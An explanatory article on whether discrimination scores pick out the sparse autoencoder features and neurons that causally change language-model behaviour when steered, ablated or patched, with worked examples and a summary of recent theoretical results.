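# Sparse autoencoder features and neurons as units for editing model behaviour: do discrimination scores find the causal ones?

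## Units, discrimination scores and edits

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes these probabilities through long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or by rewording its instructions. They can also edit the activations while the model runs. For example, they can find the part of the activations associated with flattery or toxic language and reduce it.

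A *unit* is anything in a model's activations that a researcher can score and edit on its own: a neuron, a direction, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to break activations into parts). A model can have millions of units, far too many to edit one at a time, so most researchers run the model on text that shows the behaviour and on text that doesn't. They give each unit a discrimination score, which measures how differently it activates on the two, and edit the units with the highest scores. Researchers disagree about whether those units are the ones that change the behaviour.

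### The residual stream and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes it as a direct path from the model's input to its output. A vector that a researcher adds halfway through the stack is therefore available to every later layer. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The bar is made of metal", the vector at "bar" cannot reflect the word "metal", which comes later, so the token at which a researcher reads an activation matters.

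A layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the residual stream. Each entry of the vector that goes into the second matrix is a *neuron*. Neuron $j$ has an activation $a_j$, which varies with the text, and a fixed vector $w_j$, which is its column of the second matrix. The MLP adds $\sum_j a_j w_j$, plus a constant, to the stream.

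### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons are the obvious units because they come with the model, but many of them are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a vision model that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

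The usual explanation is superposition, a hypothesis that a team at Anthropic developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network in superposition stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. If there are more concepts than neurons, each concept cannot have its own neuron, by the pigeonhole argument in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

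A small example shows how this can work. Take two neurons and three concepts, with directions $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, evenly spaced around a circle. The first neuron is nonzero for all three concepts, so it looks polysemantic. If only one concept is present, at strength 1, the dot product of the activation with each direction is 1 for that concept and $-\tfrac12$ for the other two, so setting negative values to zero recovers the concept exactly. If two concepts are present at strength 1, the dot product for each is $\tfrac12$ instead of 1. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together, which is why the theory needs them to be sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that rare concepts are the natural candidates for sharing dimensions, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

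Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the model's average loss is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, real layers often mix polysemantic neurons with cleanly interpretable ones, and recent work disputes how hard the neurons of language models are to interpret.

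If concepts are directions, one can try to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector $x$ and rebuilds it from a dictionary of $M$ learned directions, where $M$ is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. The general form, as in *Jumping Ahead* by Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), is

$$f(x)=\sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}\right),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,v_i .$$

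The left-hand equation is the encoder. Its output $f_i(x)$ is the activation of *feature* $i$, which is zero for most features on most tokens. The right-hand equation is the decoder, which produces the reconstruction $\hat x$. The feature's *decoder direction* $v_i$ is a column of the decoder's weight matrix, and it is what the feature adds to the reconstruction per unit of activation. Early SAEs used $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(0,u)$ for $\sigma$. The newer JumpReLU returns $u$ if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise, where $\theta$ is learned separately for each feature.

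Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

a reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. In the older L1 version the penalty $S$ is the sum of the feature activations, weighted in later work by the lengths of the decoder directions. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use L0, which simply counts the active features. The L1 penalty has a side effect. For a lone feature of true strength $s$ and a direction of length 1, minimising $(s-f)^2+\lambda f$ gives $f=s-\lambda/2$, so even a feature that ought to be active reads too low. A count avoids this, at the price of having no useful gradient, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues had to train the thresholds with an approximate one.

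Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. The remainder, $e=x-\hat x$, is the *error term*. For 82% of the features sampled from the smallest SAE, the best-matching neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so most of the sampled features did not simply duplicate such neurons. Features also do not match concepts one to one, since an SAE may divide one concept among several similar features (feature splitting).

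This training does not depend on the text the model produces. Bricken and colleagues note this and consider it an advantage, because a feature's downstream effects can then serve as an independent check on its meaning. But an SAE can therefore also contain a feature that reconstructs activations well and has little effect on the model's output.

### Discrimination scores

A discrimination score measures how well a unit separates examples with a behaviour from examples without it, using only the unit's activations. A unit has an activation at every token, so scoring begins by reducing each prompt to one value. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the maximum over the prompt's tokens. Templeton and colleagues typically used the activation at the last token when they searched for features, and Jørgensen and Hansen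 compute the share of tokens on which a feature fires. Let $\bar a_i^{+}$ be unit $i$'s mean value over $n_+$ prompts with the behaviour, and $\bar a_i^{-}$ its mean over $n_-$ prompts without it.

The simplest score is the activation difference,

$$\Delta_i=\bar a_i^{+}-\bar a_i^{-}.$$

Applying the same subtraction to whole residual vectors gives a direction that can itself be a unit. Contrastive activation addition, a common steering method, uses this direction.

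Cohen's $d$ divides the difference by the spread within the groups:

$$d_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{s_i},\qquad s_i=\sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)(s_i^{+})^2+(n_--1)(s_i^{-})^2}{n_++n_--2}},$$

where $s_i^{+}$ and $s_i^{-}$ are the standard deviations in the two groups. Multiplying a unit's activations by ten multiplies $\Delta_i$ by ten and leaves $d_i$ unchanged.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the order of the values. It equals the chance that a random prompt with the behaviour has a higher activation than a random prompt without it, with half credit for ties:

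$$\mathrm{AUROC}_i=P(a_i^{+}>a_i^{-})+\tfrac12\,P(a_i^{+}=a_i^{-}).$$

A unit that discriminates no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The treatment of ties matters because SAE features are zero most of the time, which makes ties at zero common. Ma and colleagues' formula gives ties no credit, so a feature that never fires would score 0 instead of 0.5.

The difference in firing frequency is $p_i^{+}-p_i^{-}$, where $p_i$ is the share of prompts on which the unit's activation exceeds some threshold, often zero. It does not measure how far the activation exceeds the threshold. Ma and colleagues instead use the ratio $(p_i^{+}+0.01)/(p_i^{-}+0.01)$, where the added constant prevents division by zero.

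One can also correlate the unit's activation with a label $y$ that is 1 when the behaviour is present and 0 when it is absent. For a yes-or-no label this adds nothing to a ranking by Cohen's $d$, because, with $N=n_++n_-$,

$$r_i=\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{d_i^2+N(N-2)/(n_+n_-)}},$$

which rises whenever $d_i$ rises. Correlation earns its keep when the behaviour comes in degrees.

A linear probe differs from all of these in scoring the units jointly. It is a simple classifier fitted to many activations at once,

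$$P(y=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-b-\sum_i \beta_i a_i\right)},$$

and the score of unit $i$ is its coefficient $\beta_i$. That coefficient depends on which other units are in the fit. If two features are near-duplicates, the fit may share the weight between them or hand nearly all of it to one, and then a feature that separates the prompts very well on its own ends up with a coefficient close to zero.

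### Three features on eight prompts

Suppose four prompts show a behaviour and four do not, and three features activate on them as follows.

| Feature | With the behaviour | Without it | Activation difference | Cohen's $d$ | AUROC | Frequency difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 4.75 | 7.0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| B | 12, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3.00 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
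| C | 30, 22, 26, 24 | 20, 18, 22, 16 | 6.50 | 2.1 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

C ranks first by activation difference because its values are high on every prompt, though its rise of 6.5 is modest relative to a base of 19. Cohen's $d$ puts A well ahead, since A's values hardly vary within each group (the pooled standard deviation is about 0.68, and $4.75/0.68\approx 7$). AUROC also puts A ahead, but only narrowly. There are 16 ways to pair a prompt with the behaviour and a prompt without it. A is higher on the prompt with the behaviour in all 16 pairs, while C is higher in 15 and tied in one, at 22.

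Feature B fires very strongly on a single prompt and never on a prompt where it shouldn't. Its AUROC is 0.63 with half credit for its 12 ties, but would be 0.25, below the chance level of 0.5, if only outright wins counted. Yet the frequency ratio ranks B first, at 26, compared with 3.9 for A and 1 for C. Depending on the score used, any of the three features can rank first.

The choice of score may matter less on real data. Ma and colleagues ranked the features of an SAE for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, by Cohen's $d$, by AUROC and by frequency ratio, and found that the three top-100 lists overlapped substantially. However, they required features to pass the same minimum thresholds under each ranking, which must have increased the overlap somewhat.

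Even if the scores agreed, they would not establish what an edit does. Every number in the table comes from the encoder's side of the SAE, but an edit acts through the decoder direction. Swapping the decoder directions of A and C would leave the table unchanged but could completely change the effect of editing either feature. The eight prompts do not rule out that no later layer uses what A writes, or that switching B on always causes the behaviour.

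### Ways of editing a unit

*Steering* in its plainest form adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$x'=x+c\,v .$$

The strength $c$ is the researcher's choice, and $v$ can be a feature's decoder direction, a neuron's output vector or a difference of means.

With an SAE one can instead *clamp* a feature, which means fixing its activation at a chosen value $\alpha$. Templeton and colleagues split the residual vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the error term, change the one feature inside the reconstruction, and add the error term back untouched. Because the decoder is linear, everything except the edited feature cancels:

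$$x'=\hat x_{\,f_i\to\alpha}+e=x+\bigl(\alpha-f_i(x)\bigr)\,v_i .$$

So clamping is steering along the decoder direction, with a strength that adjusts at each token. Without the error term, the edit would also remove whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, as much as 35% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a change in the output might come from that loss rather than from the feature.

Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position. When they fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum observed activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. They typically had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results, but at extremes such as 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely. A discrimination score describes a feature within its natural range, while the edits people care about often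 push it well outside that range.

*Ablation* removes a unit's contribution. Zero-ablation is clamping at $\alpha=0$, and mean-ablation is clamping at the feature's average $\bar f_i$ over some dataset:

$$x'=x-f_i(x)\,v_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=x+\bigl(\bar f_i-f_i(x)\bigr)\,v_i .$$

For a neuron, $a_j$ and $w_j$ replace $f_i$ and $v_i$ in the MLP's output. The edit that removes a bare direction $v$ of length 1 is $x'=x-(v\cdot x)\,v$. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean-ablation slightly more principled than zero-ablation because, they argue, zero has no special meaning for an activation. This objection to zero-ablation seems weaker for SAE features, which are zero by default.

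Zero-ablation and mean-ablation can remove very different amounts of the same feature. On the four prompts with the behaviour, zero-ablating C removes 25.5 times its decoder direction on average, most of which is also present on the other prompts. Mean-ablating C, using its average over all eight prompts, removes only 3.25 times the direction. Zero-ablating B has no effect on seven of the eight prompts because B is inactive on them. Finding out what an inactive unit would do if it fired therefore requires steering rather than ablation.

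*Patching* takes the replacement value from another run of the model. A researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves the activation, and inserts it while the model processes a destination prompt:

$$x'=x+\bigl(f_i(x_{\text{source}})-f_i(x)\bigr)\,v_i .$$

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The prompts differ only in the landmark, so any effect of the patch points to activations that deal with the landmark rather than ones that track, for instance, the language of the sentence.

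A unit can matter to a behaviour and still show no effect in a patching experiment, depending also on the direction of the patch. Patching from a prompt with the behaviour into one without it tests whether the unit is enough to produce the behaviour, and the reverse patch tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Suppose the behaviour depends on a third unit that activates only when two others are both active. Switching on either of the two alone does nothing, but switching off either one breaks the behaviour. If one active input is enough to activate the third unit, switching on either one produces the behaviour, but ablating either one has no effect while the other is still active.

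All these edits share one yardstick. The *causal effect* of an edit is the change it produces in some measure $m$ of the model's output, compared with the same run unedited:

$$\text{effect}=m(\text{edited run})-m(\text{unedited run}).$$

For short factual prompts, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for one answer minus that for another, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". For a behaviour like sycophancy, $m$ might be the share of responses a judge marks as sycophantic.

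### From the ranking to the edit

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, give the usual procedure the name "statistical top-k selection". The researcher collects outputs with and without the target behaviour, runs them through the model and its SAE, computes a score for every feature, and keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores. In their experiments $k$ runs from 100 to 1,500, so this is rarely a matter of one well-understood feature. The selected features then combine into a single steering vector,

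$$v=\sum_{i\in F^{+}}\bar f_i^{\,+}\,v_i-\sum_{i\in F^{-}}\bar f_i^{\,-}\,v_i ,$$

where $F^{+}$ holds the selected features that are more active with the behaviour, $F^{-}$ holds those more active without it, and each feature's weight is its mean activation on its own side. The last step is to add $c\,v$ to the residual stream.

Published methods differ mainly in the score they use as a proxy for an edit's effect before making the edit. DiffMean uses the difference in activation, SAIF uses the difference in firing frequency, and STA keeps only features that score well on both. SpARE uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's activation reduces uncertainty about the behaviour, and CorrSteer uses correlation.

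Choosing which units to edit by their discrimination scores means using observational evidence to plan an intervention. The scores show which units are active when the behaviour occurs, whereas an edit sets a unit to a value it would not otherwise have had and relies on the output changing. Templeton and colleagues warn that in principle "a feature could consistently respond to something, and then have no function", so they did not base their interpretations on activating examples alone.

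Templeton and colleagues tested both what one feature responds to and what it does. The feature fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on a typo in English prose. They took this to show only that the feature responds to errors in code. They then clamped it to test its effect on the model. At three times the feature's maximum activation, the model produced an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it gave the output that buggy code would have produced without the bug. This feature therefore both detected code errors and controlled whether the model acted as if one were present. Top-k selection relies on the same being true of the highest-scoring features.

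## Theory: what activation data can say about an edit

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that under certain assumptions no score computed from activations and outputs can guarantee the size of an edit's effect, or even its sign. If the highest-scoring features fail to change the behaviour, a better score of this kind or more prompts may therefore not help. They also derive an exact formula for the error of one natural prediction.

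### The effect of an edit and a probe's prediction of it

Let $x$ be the residual vectors at one layer, joined into one long vector across all token positions except the first. The rest of the model maps $x$ to an output, and $F(x)$ is some measure of that output. Guo and colleagues use the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled within each task. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", $F(x)$ is the rescaled log-probability of "Turkish".

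An edit replaces $x$ with $x+\Delta(x)$. For steering at the last token, $\Delta(x)$ is the same on every prompt, whereas for zero-ablation it varies with the feature's activation. The average causal effect of the edit is $E[F(x+\Delta(x))-F(x)]$, and its first-order part is the attribution,

$$\alpha=E\left[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\right].$$

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate of $x$. The attribution is therefore the effect the edit would have if $F$ were linear between $x$ and $x+\Delta(x)$, which is approximately true for small edits.

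A discrimination score isn't measured in these units. A Cohen's $d$ of 7 does not imply any particular change in a log-probability. To make the two comparable, Guo and colleagues turn the association into a prediction with a linear probe. They take one number from the activations, such as the dot product $q$ of the last token's residual vector with the feature's decoder direction, and fit a straight line that predicts the output $Y$ from $q$. The slope is $\beta=\mathrm{cov}(q,Y)/\mathrm{var}(q)$. If an edit changes $q$ by $\delta$ on average, the probe implies a change in the output of

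$$\rho=\delta\,\beta .$$

For a given $q$ and $Y$, rescaling a correlation gives the same slope, as does rescaling a difference in means if $Y$ takes only two values. The error of $\rho$ is therefore relevant to those scores too.

The quantities $\rho$ and $\alpha$ can disagree completely. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are equal on every prompt, and the output is $F(x)=x_2$. A probe fitted to $x_1$ has a slope of 1, which gives $\rho=1$ for an edit that adds 1 to $x_1$. But the later layers don't use $x_1$, so the attribution $\alpha$ and the actual effect are both 0. Any score computed one coordinate at a time, such as AUROC or Cohen's $d$, is the same for $x_1$ and $x_2$ because their values are identical. Two SAE features that always fire together could form such a pair, and feature splitting may produce approximate versions.

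### Directions in which the data never vary

In this example the data are also compatible with other models. Consider

$$F_t(x)=x_2+t\,(x_1-x_2).$$

Since $x_1=x_2$ on every prompt, all of these functions give the same outputs on the data. But adding 1 to $x_1$ changes the output by $t$, which could be 0, 5 or −5. Someone who sees only activations and outputs cannot determine the model's $t$.

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises this. Let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build from differences between observed activations. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to everything in $V$, and an observed activation $x_0$, and define

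$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_0).$$

For every observed $x$, the difference $x-x_0$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. The two functions therefore agree on all the data, and any score computed from the data is the same for both. But the added term changes the gradient by $\zeta$ everywhere, so the attribution shifts by $u\cdot\zeta$, where $u=E[\Delta(x)]$ is the mean edit. If $u$ has a component outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ can give the attribution any value, positive or negative.

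Considering only larger edits doesn't help, because the actual effect shifts by the same $u\cdot\zeta$. Requiring $F$ to be smooth doesn't help either, because the added term is linear and leaves the curvature of $F$ unchanged.

The proposition covers all the discrimination scores defined so far. Many of them use even less information than the proposition allows, because their labels describe the text (for instance, whether a prompt is toxic) and not the model's output. If the model didn't write the text, replacing every layer after the one where the activations are measured would not change such a score.

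### How much the proposition rules out

The proof assumes that the set of admissible functions is closed under adding linear functions, so if $F$ is a possible model, $F_\zeta$ must be too. This assumption is generous for transformers because their normalisation layers rescale the residual vector before the final output, which bounds the logits for any fixed set of weights, while $\zeta\cdot(x-x_0)$ grows without limit. The claim that the attribution could be any real number is therefore probably too strong for real architectures. It seems safe to make the weaker claim that changing how the later layers respond to a direction absent from the data would change the effect of an edit along that direction, and could leave the outputs on the data almost unchanged.

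There must also be some direction in which the activations do not vary. If they were spread over the whole space, with a probability density, $V$ would contain every direction and the proposition would leave nothing undetermined. But a finite sample of $n$ prompts can span at most $n-1$ dimensions. Guo and colleagues compare only prompts with the same task, answer and length, because a probe fitted to all of a task's prompts would mostly detect differences in answer and length. Their groups contain at most 11 prompts and so span at most 10 dimensions, while GPT-2, the smallest of their four models, has 768 at each token position. More than 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit fell outside the observed span.

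That figure depends heavily on the small size of the groups. Several thousand varied prompts could in principle span all 2,304 dimensions at one position of Gemma-2-2B, another of the four models. But the activations would hardly vary in some of those directions, so slope estimates along them would be mostly noise. More data reduces the practical problem but probably doesn't eliminate it.

Discrimination scores can still be informative where the proposition applies in full, because it concerns what the data guarantee for every admissible function, including functions that no training run would produce. Training tends to preserve computations that reduce the loss, so a model that reliably represents a behaviour may well use that representation somewhere. If so, a high score would raise the probability that an edit has an effect, by an amount that only experiments can establish. Guo and colleagues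 consider the scores useful for finding candidates. In one of their tests, ablating features chosen by an importance score based only on activations and outputs was not clearly less effective than ablating features chosen by attribution.

### What the gradient adds

A researcher who has the model's weights can evaluate the model anywhere, including along directions that never occur in the data, rather than guess which function fits the data. A single backward pass per prompt computes the gradient with respect to every coordinate of $x$, and the first-order effect of editing any feature is then a dot product with that gradient. In the two-coordinate example the gradient is $(0,1)$, which shows that the model's output does not depend on $x_1$, even though no prompt separates the two coordinates. Proposition 1 therefore limits what can be learned from the scores, or from stored activations and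 outputs alone.

The gradient also makes it possible to work out why a probe's prediction fails. Let $g=E[\nabla F(x)]$ be the mean gradient. Let $p$ be the change in the whole activation vector that normally accompanies a change of $\delta$ in the probe's reading,

$$p=\delta\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(x,q)}{\mathrm{var}(q)} .$$

Guo and colleagues' Theorem 1 is then

$$\rho-\alpha=\underbrace{(\rho-p\cdot g)}_{\text{Stein residual}}+\underbrace{(p-u)\cdot g}_{\text{omitted variable}}-\underbrace{(\alpha-u\cdot g)}_{\text{edit-gradient covariance}} .$$

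The identity is almost trivial in this form because $p\cdot g$ and $u\cdot g$ cancel. It holds exactly for any data with finite variances, as long as $q$ varies. It is useful because each bracket isolates a different mistake.

The Stein residual compares the slope of a line fitted across prompts with the model's sensitivity at each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The two are equal if $F$ is linear, or if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution that varies in every direction. Otherwise, they can differ because the output curves as the activations change.

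The omitted-variable term measures how much the output is affected by the difference between what normally changes with the probe's reading and what the edit changes. It is zero if the edit reproduces the natural pattern of change, or if the output is insensitive to the difference. The name comes from regression analysis, where leaving out a relevant variable causes its effect to be attributed to a correlated one. In the two-coordinate example, this term accounts for the entire gap. When $x_1$ rises by 1 in the data, $x_2$ also rises by 1, so $p=(1,1)$. The edit is $u=(1,0)$ and the gradient is $g=(0,1)$, so $(p-u)\cdot g=1$.

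The edit-gradient covariance is nonzero when the edit tends to be larger, or smaller, on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. The covariance is zero for a fixed steering vector but generally nonzero for ablation and clamping, because the size of those edits depends on the feature's activation.

Guo and colleagues give one small example for each term. The last column below adds the actual effect of the full edit.

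| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe, $\rho$ | Attribution, $\alpha$ | Source of the gap | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual | 4 |
| $x_1=x_2$ always | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | omitted variable | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | edit-gradient covariance | −½ |

In the first row, the line through the two data points has slope 1, but the curve has slope 3 at both of them. The third row is an ablation, and the probe happens to be exactly right. Setting $x=2$ to zero lowers the output by 1 and setting $x=0$ to zero does nothing, so the average is −½. The attribution is twice as large because it extends the slope at $x=2$ to zero, although the curve flattens on the way. Theorem 1 gives the probe's error relative to a first-order estimate, which has errors of its own when the edit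 is large, as in steering that pushes features to several times their maximum activation.

In real language models, the attribution of a steering edit was typically only 3–5% as large as the probe's slope for the features Guo and colleagues selected with their importance score.

### Ablating features that rarely fire

For zero-ablation, the attribution splits into two parts. Write $f$ for the feature's activation at one token position, measured in units that give its decoder direction length 1, and $\Gamma$ for the gradient along that direction. Then

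$$\alpha=\underbrace{-E[f]\,E[\Gamma]}_{M}\;\underbrace{-\,\mathrm{cov}(f,\Gamma)}_{C},$$

with a sum over positions if the feature is ablated at several. The first part, $M$, multiplies the feature's average activation by the model's average sensitivity. The second part, $C$, is the edit-gradient covariance.

Suppose a feature fires on one prompt in ten, with activation 10, and the model is sensitive to it only on that prompt, with $\Gamma=1$. Ablation lowers the output by 10 on that prompt, to first order, and so by 1 on average. The average activation is 1 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, so an estimate from these averages would give only $M=-0.1$ and miss $C=-0.9$, which is 90% of the effect.

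Sparse features are prone to this. If $M$ is not zero, $|C|/|M|$ equals the absolute correlation between $f$ and $\Gamma$ multiplied by both of their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute mean). A feature that fires at constant strength on 1% of prompts has a coefficient of variation of about 10. If $\Gamma$ has a coefficient of variation of 1, a correlation of 0.1 makes $|C|$ about as large as $|M|$. The covariance $C$ can also have the opposite sign to $M$ and reverse the predicted direction of the effect.

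A probe can also miss an ablation's effect entirely because it reads the wrong token. For example, a feature might fire only on "Turkey" in "In Turkey, people commonly speak", while the probe reads the last token, "speak". Ablating the feature changes nothing at "speak" in the edited layer, so the probe's reading stays the same and $\delta=0$ and $\rho=0$, whatever the attribution is. The edit can still change the answer, because attention in later layers carries information from "Turkey" to "speak".

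This situation applied to roughly 30% of the feature-task pairs Guo and colleagues tested on three of their four models. It comes from the choice of token, not from discrimination scores in general. A score that takes the maximum over the prompt, like that of Ma and colleagues, would register the feature on "Turkey". Averaging over tokens also removes most of the problem, although Guo and colleagues found that the averaged probes still tended to overstate the effects.

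### Weights that decode a signal and patterns that carry it

The vector $p$ in Theorem 1 comes from an older debate about brain imaging. Neuroscientists often train a linear classifier to distinguish two experimental conditions using many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes, and then look at which channels received large weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that interpreting the weights this way can be badly misleading. They distinguish a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from the channels, from a *pattern*, the strength of the signal in each channel.

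In their simplest example, channel 1 records a signal plus interference, such as a heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the interference. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are $(1,-1)$. Channel 2 receives as much weight as channel 1 although it contains none of the signal. It only helps cancel the interference, and statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

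A suppressor can even receive the larger weight. In their second example, the two conditions have means $(1.5,0)$ and $(-1.5,0)$, so channel 2 doesn't distinguish them at all. Within each condition, the channels have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.02&-0.30\\-0.30&0.15\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(3,0)$, or $(1,2)$. Channel 2 correlates with the condition at only 0.04 but receives twice the weight of channel 1. Using both channels instead of channel 1 alone raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92.

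For linear models, a simple correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which turns the filter into a pattern. Here $\Sigma\,(1,2)=(0.42,0)$, which correctly assigns the signal to channel 1 alone. (Using the covariance of the pooled data changes the first entry but not the zero.) *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) explains that the correction completely removes suppressors from this kind of classifier when it has no regularisation. Equivalently, each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one input and the classifier's output (*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, 2023).

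Some discrimination scores are filters and others are patterns. The coefficients of a linear probe fitted to many units at once form a filter, so a unit can score highly just because it cancels noise in other units. The activation difference is a pattern, because the difference between a unit's mean activations for the two values of a yes-or-no label is proportional to the unit's covariance with that label. In the second example, the activation difference is 3 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2.

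A pattern is a safer guide than a filter to where a signal is present, but it is still observational. Haufe and colleagues illustrate the danger of filters with a surgeon who uses classifier weights to decide where to cut, and who could remove healthy tissue while missing the region that matters. With a pattern, the surgeon would not select the heartbeat channel from the first example, but still could not tell which of two regions that always carry the same signal the patient depends on. In Guo and colleagues' two-coordinate example, the pattern is $(1,1)$ although only the second coordinate affects the output. Ranking by activation difference instead of probe coefficients therefore removes one source of error but not the omitted-variable problem.

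### Edits that work do not identify a direction either

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a successful edit also doesn't show that the model itself uses the steering direction. For small edits, the change in the logits is approximately $Jv$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $J$ is the matrix of the logits' gradients. If $Jv_0=0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then steering with $v+v_0$ has the same effect as steering with $v$. The proof relies on this linear approximation and requires such a $v_0$ to exist.

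They tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. Adding a random vector of length 1 at right angles to the steering vector had little effect on the trait in the outputs, with an average Cohen's $d$ of about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. In another test, two methods of extracting a sentiment vector from Llama produced vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 but similar effects ($d=0.19$). That result is weaker evidence than it looks, since two vectors that both do very little would also have similar effects. Still, the theoretical point means that steering can show that adding a vector changes the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour by writing that vector.

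### A toy model with known concepts

In real language models nobody knows the true directions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, therefore built a model small enough for the truth to be available. Its input is a list of 32 numbers, one per concept, each of which is zero 95% of the time. The model compresses the list to 8 dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

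Training gave earlier concepts more weight in the loss. The model dropped the ten least important ones and represented the other 22 well. The true direction of concept $i$ is column $i$ of $W$.

Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on $h$. These SAEs keep only the $k$ largest activations for each input instead of penalising activity. A good SAE had $k=4$ and a deliberately degraded one had $k=13$. For each concept, Bal looked for the feature whose decoder direction was closest to the true one, ignoring sign, and counted the concept as recovered if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90.

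Bal then ran two interventions on every match. The first ablated the matched feature while the concept was presented alone, and the second steered the feature while the concept was absent. The specificity of an edit is the change in the concept's own output divided by the average change in the other outputs.

Most of the recovered features passed. In the final, deterministic version of the experiment, the good SAE recovered all 22 concepts, and its median ablation specificity was 134. But two of the 22 matched features never fired in 500 samples containing their concept, so ablating them had no effect. The degraded SAE recovered 18 concepts, and three of its matched features were inert in the same way. On a Windows computer, it recovered 19 concepts with four inert features, because tiny rounding differences pushed one borderline feature over the threshold.

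The inert matches in the good SAE were close, with cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. Both arose because the toy model had stored pairs of concepts in almost exactly opposite directions, which lets each pair share one dimension. Concepts 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the SAE learned a single feature for both. Because SAE activations cannot be negative, the feature fired on every sample of concept 1 and on none of concept 8. Ablating it removed concept 1 with a specificity of 535 and did not affect concept 8. But when Bal forced the feature to a negative value, the output for concept 8 rose with a specificity of 310, so the feature could still steer towards that concept.

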